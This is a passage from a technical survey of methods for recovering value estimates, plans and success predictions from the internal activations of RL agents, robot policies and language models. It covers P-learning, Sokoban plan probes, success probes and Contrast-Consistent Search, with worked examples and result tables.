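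| Goal (x) | Camp (y) | Pit (z) | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.72 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.72 |

An agent trained on this reward alone would have the same Q-value in all three worlds, although the path is twice as likely to end in Pit in the first as in the second. Suppose we add a goal that gives a reward of 1 in Camp and 0 elsewhere, and the agent's Q-value for it is 0.18. Then 0.9y = 0.18, so y = 0.2, which gives x = 0.7 and z = 0.1. Doubling the original reward would not have helped, because it would have produced the same equation.

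For larger problems, Letcher and colleagues use *P-learning*. Q-learning, a standard training method, adjusts Q-values until they satisfy the Bellman equation for a fixed environment. P-learning instead keeps the Q-values fixed and adjusts a guessed model of the environment until the equation holds. If there are too few goals, the result depends on the initial guess. In the example, the basic version of P-learning, given only the original reward and a starting guess of one third for each outcome, ends at 0.573, 0.453 and 0.333. These numbers satisfy the equation but add up to 1.36, so they can't be the probabilities of the three outcomes.

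How many goals are enough depends on the environment:

- If every action has a certain result, almost any single reward function will do, because one only has to find the state whose value matches. A maze with a reward in one cell is an exception, since all cells at the same distance from it have the same value. Adding a small random amount to each cell's reward breaks the ties.
- If chance is involved and an action could lead to any state, it is enough to have as many goals as states, for example one goal for reaching each state.
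- If an action can lead to at most N states, N − 1 suitable goals are enough when those states are known, as in the example above, and 2N − 1 when they are not.
- If states vary continuously, the goals usually have to cover a region of the space. Where chance is also involved, the proofs apply only to agents that follow the same policy for every goal.

Q-values for more policies or discount factors can't generally replace Q-values for more rewards. Letcher and colleagues constructed environments whose transition probabilities can't be determined from the Q-values for any single reward, even with every policy and discount factor included.

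In experiments, far fewer goals than the theory requires were often enough. The team checked a recovered model either by measuring its error directly or by training a new policy inside it and testing that policy in the real environment on goals the agent had never seen.

| Environment | Goals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of 68 cells, no chance | 1 | Exact recovery |
| Same grid, half of all moves veer sideways | 4 | New policy within about 1% of the best return |
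| Same grid, four cells teleport the agent at random | 20 | New policy within about 0.1% of the best return |
| Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints | 4 | Normalised squared error of 0.00012 |
| MountainCar, a car that must climb out of a valley | 4 | Normalised squared error of 0.0067 |

The team built into the method the fact that the agent could only stay put or reach a neighbouring cell, which contributed to the result for the sideways moves.

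The Reacher result is surprising because the agent's Q-values were poor, with an error of 0.57 on the same measure. A likely reason is that a Q-value adds up rewards over many steps, so small inconsistencies can accumulate. With the discount of 0.99 used here, an error repeated at every step can grow a hundredfold. P-learning compares each state only with the states one step later, so it avoids most of this accumulation.

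P-learning recovers the transitions implied by the agent's estimates, which may differ from the real ones. In the earlier example of the careful path that decays after training, the agent's Q-value stays at 0.72. With Goal and Pit as the only outcomes, solving the equation gives a success probability of 0.8 instead of the true 0.3. The method would therefore reveal the outdated expectation behind the agent's value estimate.

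P-learning would not expose the agent's goal. Letcher and colleagues trained one MountainCar agent to reach certain positions and another to reach certain velocities, and the two recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. P-learning also requires the rewards as an input, whereas methods that infer a reward from behaviour treat it as the unknown. It works only on agents that output Q-values, so it can't be used on the Crafter agent or the Pong policy network described earlier. Letcher and colleagues have not tested it in very large environments.

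### Predicting what an agent will do

Two very different futures can have the same value, as the example with Camp showed, so a value estimate isn't enough to tell which events an agent expects. A plan includes the events but may leave out how likely they are. For example, "take the careful path" is the same plan whether the path succeeds 80% or 30% of the time.

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared how well different agents' internal computations predict their behaviour. The agents played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The comparison covered four agents:

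- MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly, by trying out moves in a learned model of the game before acting.
- DRC, short for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, has no such model, but it solves more levels when given extra time to compute. Chung and colleagues class it as an implicit planner.
- IMPALA is an ordinary actor-critic agent and served as the non-planner.

For each agent, Chung and colleagues trained a separate network on up to 50,000 recorded steps to predict the agent's next five actions. A prediction counted as correct only if all five actions were right. For MuZero, accuracy was 40% when the predictor saw only the board and the current action, and 87% when it also saw the line of play that MuZero's search had visited most often. The internal activations of DRC and IMPALA improved predictions only moderately. Chung and colleagues could not tell whether these activations contained a plan or just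 a more convenient description of the board.

The team also tried simulation, which means training a model of the game and watching what the agent does inside it. With an accurate model, simulation predicted the behaviour of DRC and IMPALA even better than the explicit planners' plans predicted theirs. The team then made the models less accurate in three ways: by shrinking them, by randomly cancelling a quarter of the agent's moves, and by showing the agent in slightly wrong positions. Action predictions generally lost more accuracy with simulation than with plans. An agent that plans with a faulty model still tends to follow its plan, so even a mistaken plan can predict what the agent will do.

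Another test was to predict whether the agent would step on a particular tile within five moves. The tile was blue but had no effect on the game. Using the activations of DRC and IMPALA did not improve these predictions, probably because the networks did not learn to represent a tile that didn't affect the reward. This matters for safety because the events an operator most wants to predict may also have no effect on the reward.

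### A plan inside a Sokoban agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan in DRC's activations. DRC keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board. For every square, they trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes could also predict "never", which was correct for most squares.

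They compared these probes with linear probes trained on the raw board. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a probe's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Averaging F1 over the five possible answers keeps a probe from scoring well by always answering "never". The scores for the agent's activations come from its best layer.

| Prediction | Squares the probe sees | Agent's activations | Raw board |
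|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next approach | 1 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent's next approach | 3 × 3 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Next box push | 1 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Next box push | 3 × 3 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The raw contents of one square are of almost no use for predicting its future, so it is fairer to compare the agent's activations with the raw contents of nine squares. Predictions from the activations are still far better, and including the activations for neighbouring squares improves them little. The network evidently computes where things will go and stores its predictions square by square.

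The decoded plans also improved when the agent had extra time before acting. Bush and colleagues built levels in which the obvious first push moves a box into the way of a corridor that has another box at its far end. The agent solved at least half the levels with the shortest corridors without extra time, but it had to stand still for three steps first to solve half of those with the longest. In examples of the decoded plans, a path grew backwards from the far end of the corridor to the entrance, and the plan then changed to one in which the agent pushed the first box out of the way.

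To test whether the agent uses the plan, the team tried to steer it onto longer routes. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally takes the short route. The team added the probe's "never" vector to the squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. When they did this at the last layer, the agent solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of the levels with two agent routes and 80.6% of those with two box routes. With random vectors of similar size, it did so in 27.8% and 4.1%, though the first rate varied greatly between sets of random vectors.

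Steering was less reliable on ordinary hard levels. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) found that a probe for box pushes could predict moves 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing the activations along that probe's directions redirected a box in 82.5% of cases, if any of the three alternative directions counted as a success. Attempts to redirect the agent succeeded in only 20.7% of cases.

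The probes were part of the problem. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that particular channels of the network, each a grid of activations covering the board, directly represent moves in one direction. Editing the channels for the agent's movement succeeded in 53.2% of cases. The earlier probes had also put weight on channels that only correlated with the plan, which helped them predict it but made them worse for steering.

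### How the plan relates to the value estimate

DRC also has a critic, so its plan and its value estimate can be compared. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the critic's output from the activations of the whole board, and these explained 97.7% to 99.7% of its variance, depending on the layer. A high figure is unsurprising, since the network computes the critic's output from these activations. The probes did almost as well when the activations were first averaged over the board, which is more informative. The agent loses 0.1 reward with each step, so the number of squares it will step on almost fully determines the value. Taufeeque and colleagues think that the probes were indirectly counting those squares.

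If this is right, the critic's estimate largely summarizes the plan, so mistakes in the plan would also make the estimate wrong. For example, a plan that includes an impossible push would lead to a confident but wrong value.

The plan, in turn, does not seem to depend on the critic's estimate. The 2024 study looked for separate values attached to competing plans and found none. The 2025 study found competing paths in the activations, with the stronger path suppressing the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues compare these activations to Q-values because targets strengthen a path and obstacles weaken it. But the activations don't encode a path's length, even though the training reward penalises every step. The network extends all paths at the same limited speed, so a short path usually connects a box to a target first and then suppresses the others. The agent therefore tends to take short routes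 without storing a lower value for long ones.

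## Training a probe on observed outcomes

Most language models and robot policies have no critic whose output researchers could read. Instead, researchers usually let the system attempt many tasks, record how each attempt ended, and train a probe to predict the outcome from the activations during the attempt.

### From recorded runs to a fitted probe

The runs must include both successes and failures, because the probe learns to tell them apart. Researchers then choose which layers and moments to take activations from. If the model's weights are public, they can make this choice after the runs, because feeding the saved text of a run through the model again reproduces its activations. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* replays its runs in this way and samples layers 10, 20, 30 and 40 of a 40-layer model.

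A linear probe with 2,048 weights can fit the outcomes of a thousand training runs perfectly, even if those outcomes are random. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and judge the probe only on runs it wasn't fitted to. If runs of the same task appear in both the training and test sets, the probe can score well just by recognising tasks that usually fail. The experiment keeps all runs of a task in the same set and chooses the penalty strength without using the test runs. Its baseline predicts outcomes from the position in the text, the logarithm of that position, and the number of turns so far. A probe that can't beat this baseline may only be measuring how long the run has lasted.

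### Choosing what the probe should predict

The easiest target to obtain is the return that the agent went on to receive in that run. In the four-state world, an attempt that reaches B returns 0.9 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so this target misses the true value of 0.72 by either 0.18 or 0.72. The target is unbiased because these errors average to zero, and a probe trained on thousands of visits to B would predict close to 0.72. But a language model working on a long task almost never produces the same text twice, so each set of activations comes with one noisy outcome, and the probe has to average over similar situations rather than identical ones.

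Researchers can reduce the noise by running the agent several times from the same point and averaging the returns. For B, the standard deviation is 0.36 for a single return and 0.11 for an average of ten. About 77% of these averages fall within 0.09 of the true value.

Averaging also changes how good a probe looks. A common score for numerical predictions is R², the share of the variation in the target that the predictions account for. In the earlier example of an equal mixture of two tasks with success chances of 0.8 and 0.2 at B, a perfect value estimate gets an R² of 0.36 against single returns and 0.85 against averages of ten. The estimate is the same in both cases, so R² figures from studies with different targets aren't comparable.

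This requires ten times as many continuations and a way to return the environment to B each time. *ProAct* (2026) uses a random policy to play out continuations because using the language model would have taken too much computation. The random policy is fast, but the resulting estimates are of its own value, not the agent's. At B, choosing between the careful and hasty paths at random gives a value of 0.585, while the agent's policy gives 0.72.

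A probe trained to estimate a model's average reward on a problem may read activations from the end of one attempt. If the training target includes that attempt's reward, the probe can reduce its error by detecting whether the attempt succeeded. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), which estimates average reward for use in training, avoids this by averaging only the rewards of the other attempts at the same problem.

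*Bootstrapping* replaces the observed outcome of the rest of the run with the probe's own estimate for the next state, as temporal-difference learning does. The target for A is then 0.9 times the probe's output at B. If that output is 0.72, every attempt gives A the correct target of 0.648, whether it later succeeds or fails. If the output is 0.5, every attempt gives 0.45, and more visits to A won't help until the estimate at B improves. Bootstrapped estimates are consistent from one step to the next, but they can still all be wrong.

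Bootstrapping can also supply a target for unfinished runs. *Divergent Paths* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning methods have long cut runs off at a fixed length and used a critic to estimate the unobserved return. Treating the cut-off as a real ending would bias the target.

Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, trained a Llama-2-7B language model to act in text-based simulations and used averaged continuations to label each of its steps. They converted the averages into "success" or "failure" with a statistical rule that limited each kind of mislabelling to 10%, and left out steps that could be either. They trained a separate probe for every layer and step number, so no probe could benefit from knowing the step number.

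In ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, accuracy ranged from 83% to 100% on familiar tasks and from 50% to 100% on unfamiliar ones. In ALFWorld, a household simulation, it was 60% to 95%. Kaur and colleagues suspect that ALFWorld was harder because it gives a single reward at the end, whereas ScienceWorld gives partial credit for sub-goals, which makes the averages more precise. Leaving out the ambiguous steps made prediction easier in both. Few labelled steps seem to have remained late in the unfamiliar runs, judging by scores such as 75% and 50%.

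### Robot policies that learned only to imitate

Vision-language-action policies take camera images and an instruction and output a robot's movements. They learn by imitating recorded actions, so they are never trained to estimate success. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* tests whether their activations contain such an estimate anyway. It mainly uses 311,719 moments from 1,400 successful and failed runs in LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated tasks such as pushing a plate or opening a drawer.

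The probe's target is the observed discounted return, with a reward of 1 on completion and γ = 0.99. At step t of a successful run of T steps, the target is γ^(T−1−t), which equals 1 at the last step and 0.37 at the step 100 earlier. For a failed run, the target is 0 at every step. The team avoided bootstrapping because it can be unstable on activations that never had to be consistent from step to step, which would make a probe's failure hard to interpret.

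The table gives the R² of linear probes, using the best layer of each network:

| Input to the probe | New runs of familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (robot policy) | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Pi0.5 (robot policy) | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| SmolVLA (robot policy) | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Pi0 (robot policy) | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| DINOv2 (general image model) | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP (image and caption model) | 0.67 | 0.51 |
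| Random projection, with no learning | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| The robot's sensors of its own position | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Fraction of the run elapsed | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Task identity | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Elapsed time and task identity alone explain almost nothing. Another test compared pairs of moments from the same task and time step, with targets at least 0.2 apart. A probe on Pi0.5 ranked 94% of 4,605 pairs correctly, and ten probes with different layers and random seeds averaged 92%. Randomly swapping the labels within pairs reduced the score to 50%.

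This rules out the two shortcuts, but both runs in a pair can be successful. At step 80, a run that will succeed at step 100 has a target of 0.83, and one that will succeed at step 150 has a target of 0.50. A probe can rank that pair by judging which scene looks closer to completion.

The two image models were not trained to control a robot, yet they score nearly as well as the best policies. Pi0.5's best score also comes from the part that processes images. Much of the signal is evidently available in any good description of the scene, so the result is weak evidence that the policies compute their own chances of success.

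Changing the instruction while keeping the image gives another reason for doubt. A policy's expected success should usually be higher for the task it has been working on than for an unrelated one. One Pi0.5 probe scored the original instruction higher in 54% of pairs, and a probe with a different random seed did so in 45%. On the task of opening the top drawer, the first probe scored the original instruction higher in only 9% of pairs.

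Transfer to new tasks also failed badly in RobotWin, another set of simulated tasks. Pi0.5's image features gave an R² of 0.87 on familiar tasks and −0.85 on unfamiliar ones. A negative R² means that the predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

The team then used a Pi0.5 probe to choose actions. At each decision, the policy generated 16 candidate action sequences, and a simulator ran the first five actions of each. If any candidates completed the task, the selector chose the one with the highest probe score from among them. Otherwise, it chose the candidate with the highest sum of probe score and simulator reward.

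| Task | Policy's default choice | Random candidate | Selector with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push plate | 26.7% | 33.7% | 44.3% |
| Wine rack | 35.7% | 36.0% | 44.0% |
| Open middle drawer | 38.7% | 37.3% | 39.3% |

The selector clearly helped on two of the three tasks, though on the plate task it took about 22 times as long as the default. It is uncertain how much of the gain came from the probe, because the selector also used the simulator's reward and had access to each candidate's outcome. A comparison with a selector that used the simulator but no probe would have been more informative.

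### Predicting whether an answer will be right

On questions with checkable answers, the value to probe for is the probability that the model's final answer will be correct. Researchers have probed for it at three stages.

The earliest point to apply a probe is before the model writes anything. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne et al., 2025) does this for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using the activations at the last token of each question. Training the probe means averaging the activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly and, separately, for the others. The probe then scores each new question by its position along the line between the two averages.

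They trained the probe on TriviaQA, a large set of general-knowledge questions, and compared it with two alternatives. One was a classifier that learned from the same outcomes but received only a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate model. The other was the confidence that the model stated when asked. The table shows the range of AUROC across the six models:

| Test questions | Probe | Question text only | Stated confidence |
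|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On TriviaQA itself, the question's text alone was a better predictor than the activations for five of the six models. The activations predicted better when the topic changed, which suggests that they carry information about the model's own knowledge and not only about the question's wording. Some models occasionally replied "I don't know", and the probe gave those questions even lower scores than the ones the models got wrong.

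The probe was almost useless on word problems. Probes trained on word problems did reasonably well, so the activations do contain relevant information, but along a different direction. The largest model's stated confidence predicted its success on simple arithmetic better than the probe did, with an AUROC of 0.91 against 0.84.

A probe can also make predictions while a model is still reasoning. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B solve maths problems step by step. They trained small neural networks to predict whether a solution would be correct, using activations taken after each tenth of it. Half the solutions in each test set were correct, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For comparison, they trained a classifier on features from BERT, an older language model that received only the text.

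| Model and problems | Text only, at the start | Probe, at the start | Probe, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, algebra (AQuA) | 53.5% | 60.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama, olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% | 75.9% |
| Llama, school exams | 66.2% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| Mistral, algebra (AQuA) | 60.1% | 64.7% | 80.2% |
| Mistral, olympiad | 68.8% | 71.8% | 75.9% |
| Mistral, school exams | 65.5% | 67.1% | 71.4% |

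The probe's lead over the text is small on school exams, and with about 1,000 test problems it could be due to chance. On olympiad problems, the probe predicted no better after Llama's whole solution than at the start. Afzal and colleagues suggest that the early activations may already encode the final answer, but their follow-up counts against this. When they interrupted Llama halfway through an olympiad problem and asked for its answer, it matched the eventual answer in only 28 of 100 cases. Both findings would be explained if the early activations encoded the problem's difficulty. Since each model gave only one answer per problem, the experiment can't separate information about difficulty from information about the particular attempt.

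Reasoning models, which write long solutions before giving a final answer, often reach an intermediate answer and then check it or try another route. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) split such solutions at words like "wait" and "alternatively". Another language model extracted the intermediate answer from each piece and marked it right or wrong. The paper trained a probe to predict this mark from the last layer's activations at the end of the piece. The probe could have one hidden layer, but a linear probe often did just as well.

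The test covered six models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on three sets of maths problems and KnowLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The best AUROC was above 0.9, for a 32-billion-parameter model on problems from the AIME competition, though that test contained only 104 intermediate answers to 25 problems. The table shows how well the probes transferred for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
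|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The maths probes do poorly on logic, but even the probe trained on logic reaches only 0.67 there. The logic probe ranks maths answers fairly well, but its probabilities are much less reliable. On average they differ from the actual success rates by 0.17 to 0.31 on the maths sets, compared with 0.07 on logic. An operator could use the logic probe to decide which maths answers to check first, but should not take an output of 0.9 to mean a 90% chance of being right.

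The signal also appears before the intermediate answer. On MATH, the probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a piece, 69% halfway and 79% at the end. The late rise suggests the probe picks up information about the attempt as it unfolds.

### Decodable information can go unused

A probe can decode information that the network never uses, because the probe learns from graded answers that the model lacks and can combine activations in a way that no later layer does. Zhang and colleagues looked for such unused information in the Llama model by stopping it as soon as the probe's output passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, accuracy on MATH stayed at 88.6% and the model wrote 19% fewer tokens. With 0.85, accuracy was 88.2% and the model wrote 24% fewer. They conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is correct but make poor use of it. That seems right for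 the decision to stop. The Llama model was trained to imitate long solutions from another model, so it may continue checking because the solutions it imitated include such checking, whatever its activations contain.

An accurate estimate of success may not help a model correct its mistakes. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) trained a probe to predict how often a model would reach the right answer after asking a question about its own partial solution. When the predicted rate was low, the model received an answer to its question, usually from a copy of itself, and rewrote the doubtful step. The predictions were reasonably accurate, but the rewrites made correct solutions wrong as often as they fixed wrong ones.

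Interventions give more direct evidence that a model uses the information a probe finds. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a number puzzle and traced how it checked its solutions. Disabling as few as three attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, could stop the model from verifying its work. Kaur and colleagues added a "success" direction to their ScienceWorld agent's activations at the third step, which raised its performance by only 1.1%.

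Information can be easy to decode and still useless to the system, most clearly when a planner compares activations directly. Suppose one activation encodes a block's distance from its target on a scale from 0 to 0.01, and another encodes the room's brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. A linear probe can multiply the first by 100 and recover the distance perfectly, but a planner that measures how far apart two sets of activations are will respond almost entirely to brightness.

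In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied a planner that uses a learned model to predict the activations each candidate series of actions would lead to. The planner chooses the series whose predicted activations are closest to those for an image of the goal. They trained the model in four ways and tested it on PushT, a simulated task of pushing a block into position. They also fitted linear probes for the state of the scene, the action just taken, and the action taken towards the goal in a demonstration.

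| Training | State R² | Action R² | Goal-action R² | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 49.3% |
| Also predicts the action between two moments | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 64.0% |
| Also predicts that action, the action towards the goal, and stand-ins for reward and value | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 71.3% |
| Also predicts that action and the action towards the goal | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 92.7% |

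The methods' probe scores differ by at most 0.03, but their success rates differ by up to 43 percentage points. This is partly because the extra training made the planner's distances a better guide to real results. Over random plans, the rank correlation between distances and results rose from 0.28 with the basic method to 0.41–0.42 with the others. This can't explain why the last method did so much better than the second, since their correlations were almost equal.

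The table doesn't report R² for value, so the comparison is a reason for caution about probes in general, not a direct test of value probes. Each row also comes from a single training run with one pass through the data. After ten passes, the best method reached 98.7%, compared with a published 96% for the basic method, so much of the difference was in how quickly the activations became useful to the planner.

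## Finding a value estimate without reward labels

One way to find a value estimate without reward labels is to write down how any value estimate must behave, then search the agent's activations for something that behaves that way. A probe trained on graded runs can't show what an unfamiliar agent is pursuing, because the grades already assume a reward.

### Searching by relations

In *Searching for a model's concepts by their shape*, Hänni described this approach on behalf of a small research team. It has four steps:

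1. List relations that the quantity must satisfy.
2. Turn each relation into a penalty that is zero when the relation holds and grows as it fails. The weighted sum of the penalties is the *loss*.
3. Search for a direction in activation space whose readings, over many inputs, give the lowest loss.
4. Ask whether anything else the network might represent would satisfy the relations equally well. If so, add a relation that rules it out.

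Suppose a model assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is, but nobody knows which outcomes it rates highly, so there are no labels to train a probe on. The utility of a gamble should equal the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. One could search for a direction with that property, but this would not single out utility because, as Hänni notes, the expectation of any quantity has the same property. In the four-state world, for example, expected visits to Pit average over gambles in the same way as expected visits to Goal.

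Supervised probing fits the same scheme, with one relation for each labelled example. Hänni argues that a quantity picked out by a few relations must be a natural one for the model, whereas a probe that needs thousands of labels is much weaker evidence of this. But too few relations will lead the search to a different quantity, and too many may specify one that the model doesn't represent.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

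Hänni was generalising a method for finding a different quantity, truth. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to know whether a language model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones, even when its answers are wrong. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), takes a yes-or-no question and writes it out twice, once followed by "Yes" (x⁺) and once by "No" (x⁻). A linear probe turns the activations for each version into a probability p that the version is true. Training minimises the sum of two penalties, averaged over all the questions:

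consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first penalty is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet that condition, so the second penalises a probe unless one of the probabilities is near zero. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that outputs 0.5 for both has a loss of 0.25.

A direction that only tracks whether the text ends with "Yes" also satisfies both conditions, because each pair has one text that ends with "Yes" and one that ends with "No". Burns and colleagues therefore subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts. The loss also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". In their tests, they chose the end that gave the higher accuracy, which requires labels,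 though they describe a way to avoid this in principle.

CCS was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten sets of questions. Reading the answer from the model's output, after correcting for a bias towards particular answers, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions in front of the prompt to mislead the models. This lowered the accuracy of one model's output from 80.4% to 70.9%, but didn't lower the accuracy of CCS on that model.

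### The Pong project

Dumas and colleagues, whose team included Hänni, adapted CCS for the Pong experiment described earlier. The two players' views of the same moment, s₁ and s₂, take the place of the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question, and the consistency condition for a value estimate v becomes

v(s₁) = −v(s₂)

The team trained agents to play Pong with proximal policy optimisation, the method used for the Crafter agent. Each agent first played against itself, then against a random mix of itself and its earlier versions. The team mostly studied the best of the agents with separate actor and critic networks. Because the networks were separate, training the critic could not directly shape the actor's activations.

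The team let two agents play and recorded both agents' views at every time step. They ran both views through a network, saved the activations at one layer, and trained a probe on those activations to output opposite values for the two views. A probe that always outputs 0 would meet this requirement, so they added an "informative" term to the loss to rule that out. For comparison, they trained supervised probes on each layer to predict the critic's output.

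In the critic's last layer, the search found a direction that behaved like value, at least with some versions of the informative term. This is a modest success, since the critic computes its value estimate from that layer. In the actor, the probe's output instead followed which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching, and changing the weight of the informative term made little difference. The supervised probes did find value in the actor, so the search seems to have missed information that was there.

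Both findings are based on watching the probes' outputs during games. The team did not compare these outputs quantitatively with the true returns, or even with the critic's output. The critic was a poor reference, because it rated most positions as about even until the ball had passed the agent. A supervised probe could match it fairly well just by detecting that the ball had got past the paddle. A commenter suggested moving the paddle to miss the ball by increasing amounts, to see whether the probe's output fell as an expected reward should.

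### Why the side of the ball satisfies the loss

Suppose a feature equals +1 when the ball is on the player's own side and −1 when it is on the other side. The values from the two players' views always add up to zero, so the feature meets the consistency condition exactly, even though the ball's side is a weak predictor of who will win the point.

The feature can even have a lower loss than the true value. For illustration only, the example below uses made-up values and an informative term of 1 − v², which is largest when v is 0.

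| Moment | Ball feature, two views | Penalty | True value, two views | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball on player 1's side, easy to return | +1, −1 | 0 | +0.1, −0.1 | 0.99 |
| Ball on player 1's side, out of reach | +1, −1 | 0 | −0.9, +0.9 | 0.19 |
| Ball on player 2's side, easy to return | −1, +1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1.00 |

Most moments in an even game have a value near zero, but the informative term penalises a probe for correctly reporting this, so it favours exaggerated estimates. Hänni had noted in advance that applying an odd function to the correct values, such as one that pushes them all towards +1 or −1, leaves the two views equal and opposite and may lower the loss.

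Hänni suggested a calibration test to catch such errors, which takes the states that the probe rates between −0.2 and −0.1 and checks that their average outcome is about −0.15. The ball feature would fail badly, since a reading of +1 should mean a certain win. But the test uses outcomes, so checking the probe still requires reward labels.

Another remedy is to remove the unwanted feature before searching, as Burns and colleagues did for "Yes" and "No". In Pong, one could subtract separate averages for moments with the ball on each side. Dumas and colleagues tried some normalisation but never tested it thoroughly. They expect removing features to be feasible in Pong but difficult in complex games, where someone would have to identify every prominent feature. It could also remove part of the value estimate, since a player's chances may depend on where the ball is. Later, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised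 Probing of Knowledge* (2024) sorted the pairs into clusters by their activations and normalised each cluster separately, so nobody has to name the unwanted features.

### A proposal for single-player games

Most agents have no opponent whose view could complete the pair. When a commenter asked about such cases, Dumas and colleagues shared notes by their co-author Robert Klassert. The notes propose recording a near-optimal policy and several noisy versions of it, then fitting probes that turn the activations into value estimates for each. The loss would combine some of four terms:

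| Term | What it asks of the estimates | Uses the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman error | Each state's estimate equals the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state | Yes |
| Return error | Each state's estimate is close to the return that followed | Yes |
| Variance | Estimates differ between states | No |
| Inequalities | In every state, the policy's value is at least as high as each noisy version's | No |

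Training on the return error alone is the supervised training of the previous section. The first two terms prompted the commenter's objection to using the true reward, described earlier. The commenter suggested learning from how a feature affects the agent's behaviour instead, but conceded that it is hard to separate what happens from what the agent expected to happen.

Nor can one simply treat the reward in the Bellman error as unknown. For any estimate V whatsoever, there is a reward that makes the Bellman equation hold exactly:

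r(s) = V(s) − γE[V(s')]

For example, a V of 0.5 in A and B, 0 in Goal and 1 in Pit is correct if the reward is 0.05 in A, 0.32 in B, 0 in Goal and 1 in Pit. The equation rules out no choice of V unless the reward is restricted, for example by requiring it to be zero in most states.

The inequalities are the most interesting part of the proposal, because they rely on the policy being good at something without specifying what. They may also fit the agent's expectations better than its actual results. Suppose the careful path has decayed and now succeeds 30% of the time, and a noisy version of the policy takes the hasty path on half its attempts. The noisy version now earns more from B than the original policy does, 0.36 compared with 0.27. But an agent that still expects the old success rate would estimate 0.72 for itself and 0.585 for the noisy version, which satisfies the inequality.

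As they stand, though, the inequalities are very weak. The proposal fits a separate probe for each noisy version of the policy, and each probe has its own constant term, so any feature can satisfy the inequalities. For example, the probe for the original policy could output the brightness of the screen, and the probes for the noisy versions could output the same brightness minus a constant. The variance term wouldn't prevent this, because brightness varies too. The notes describe a plan and report no experiments.

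### The problem of prominent features

The failure in Pong is an instance of a more general problem. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves that a probe can achieve a perfect CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. Let h be 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let the probe output p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The two outputs add up to 1, so the consistency penalty is zero. One of them is 0, so the confidence penalty is zero too.

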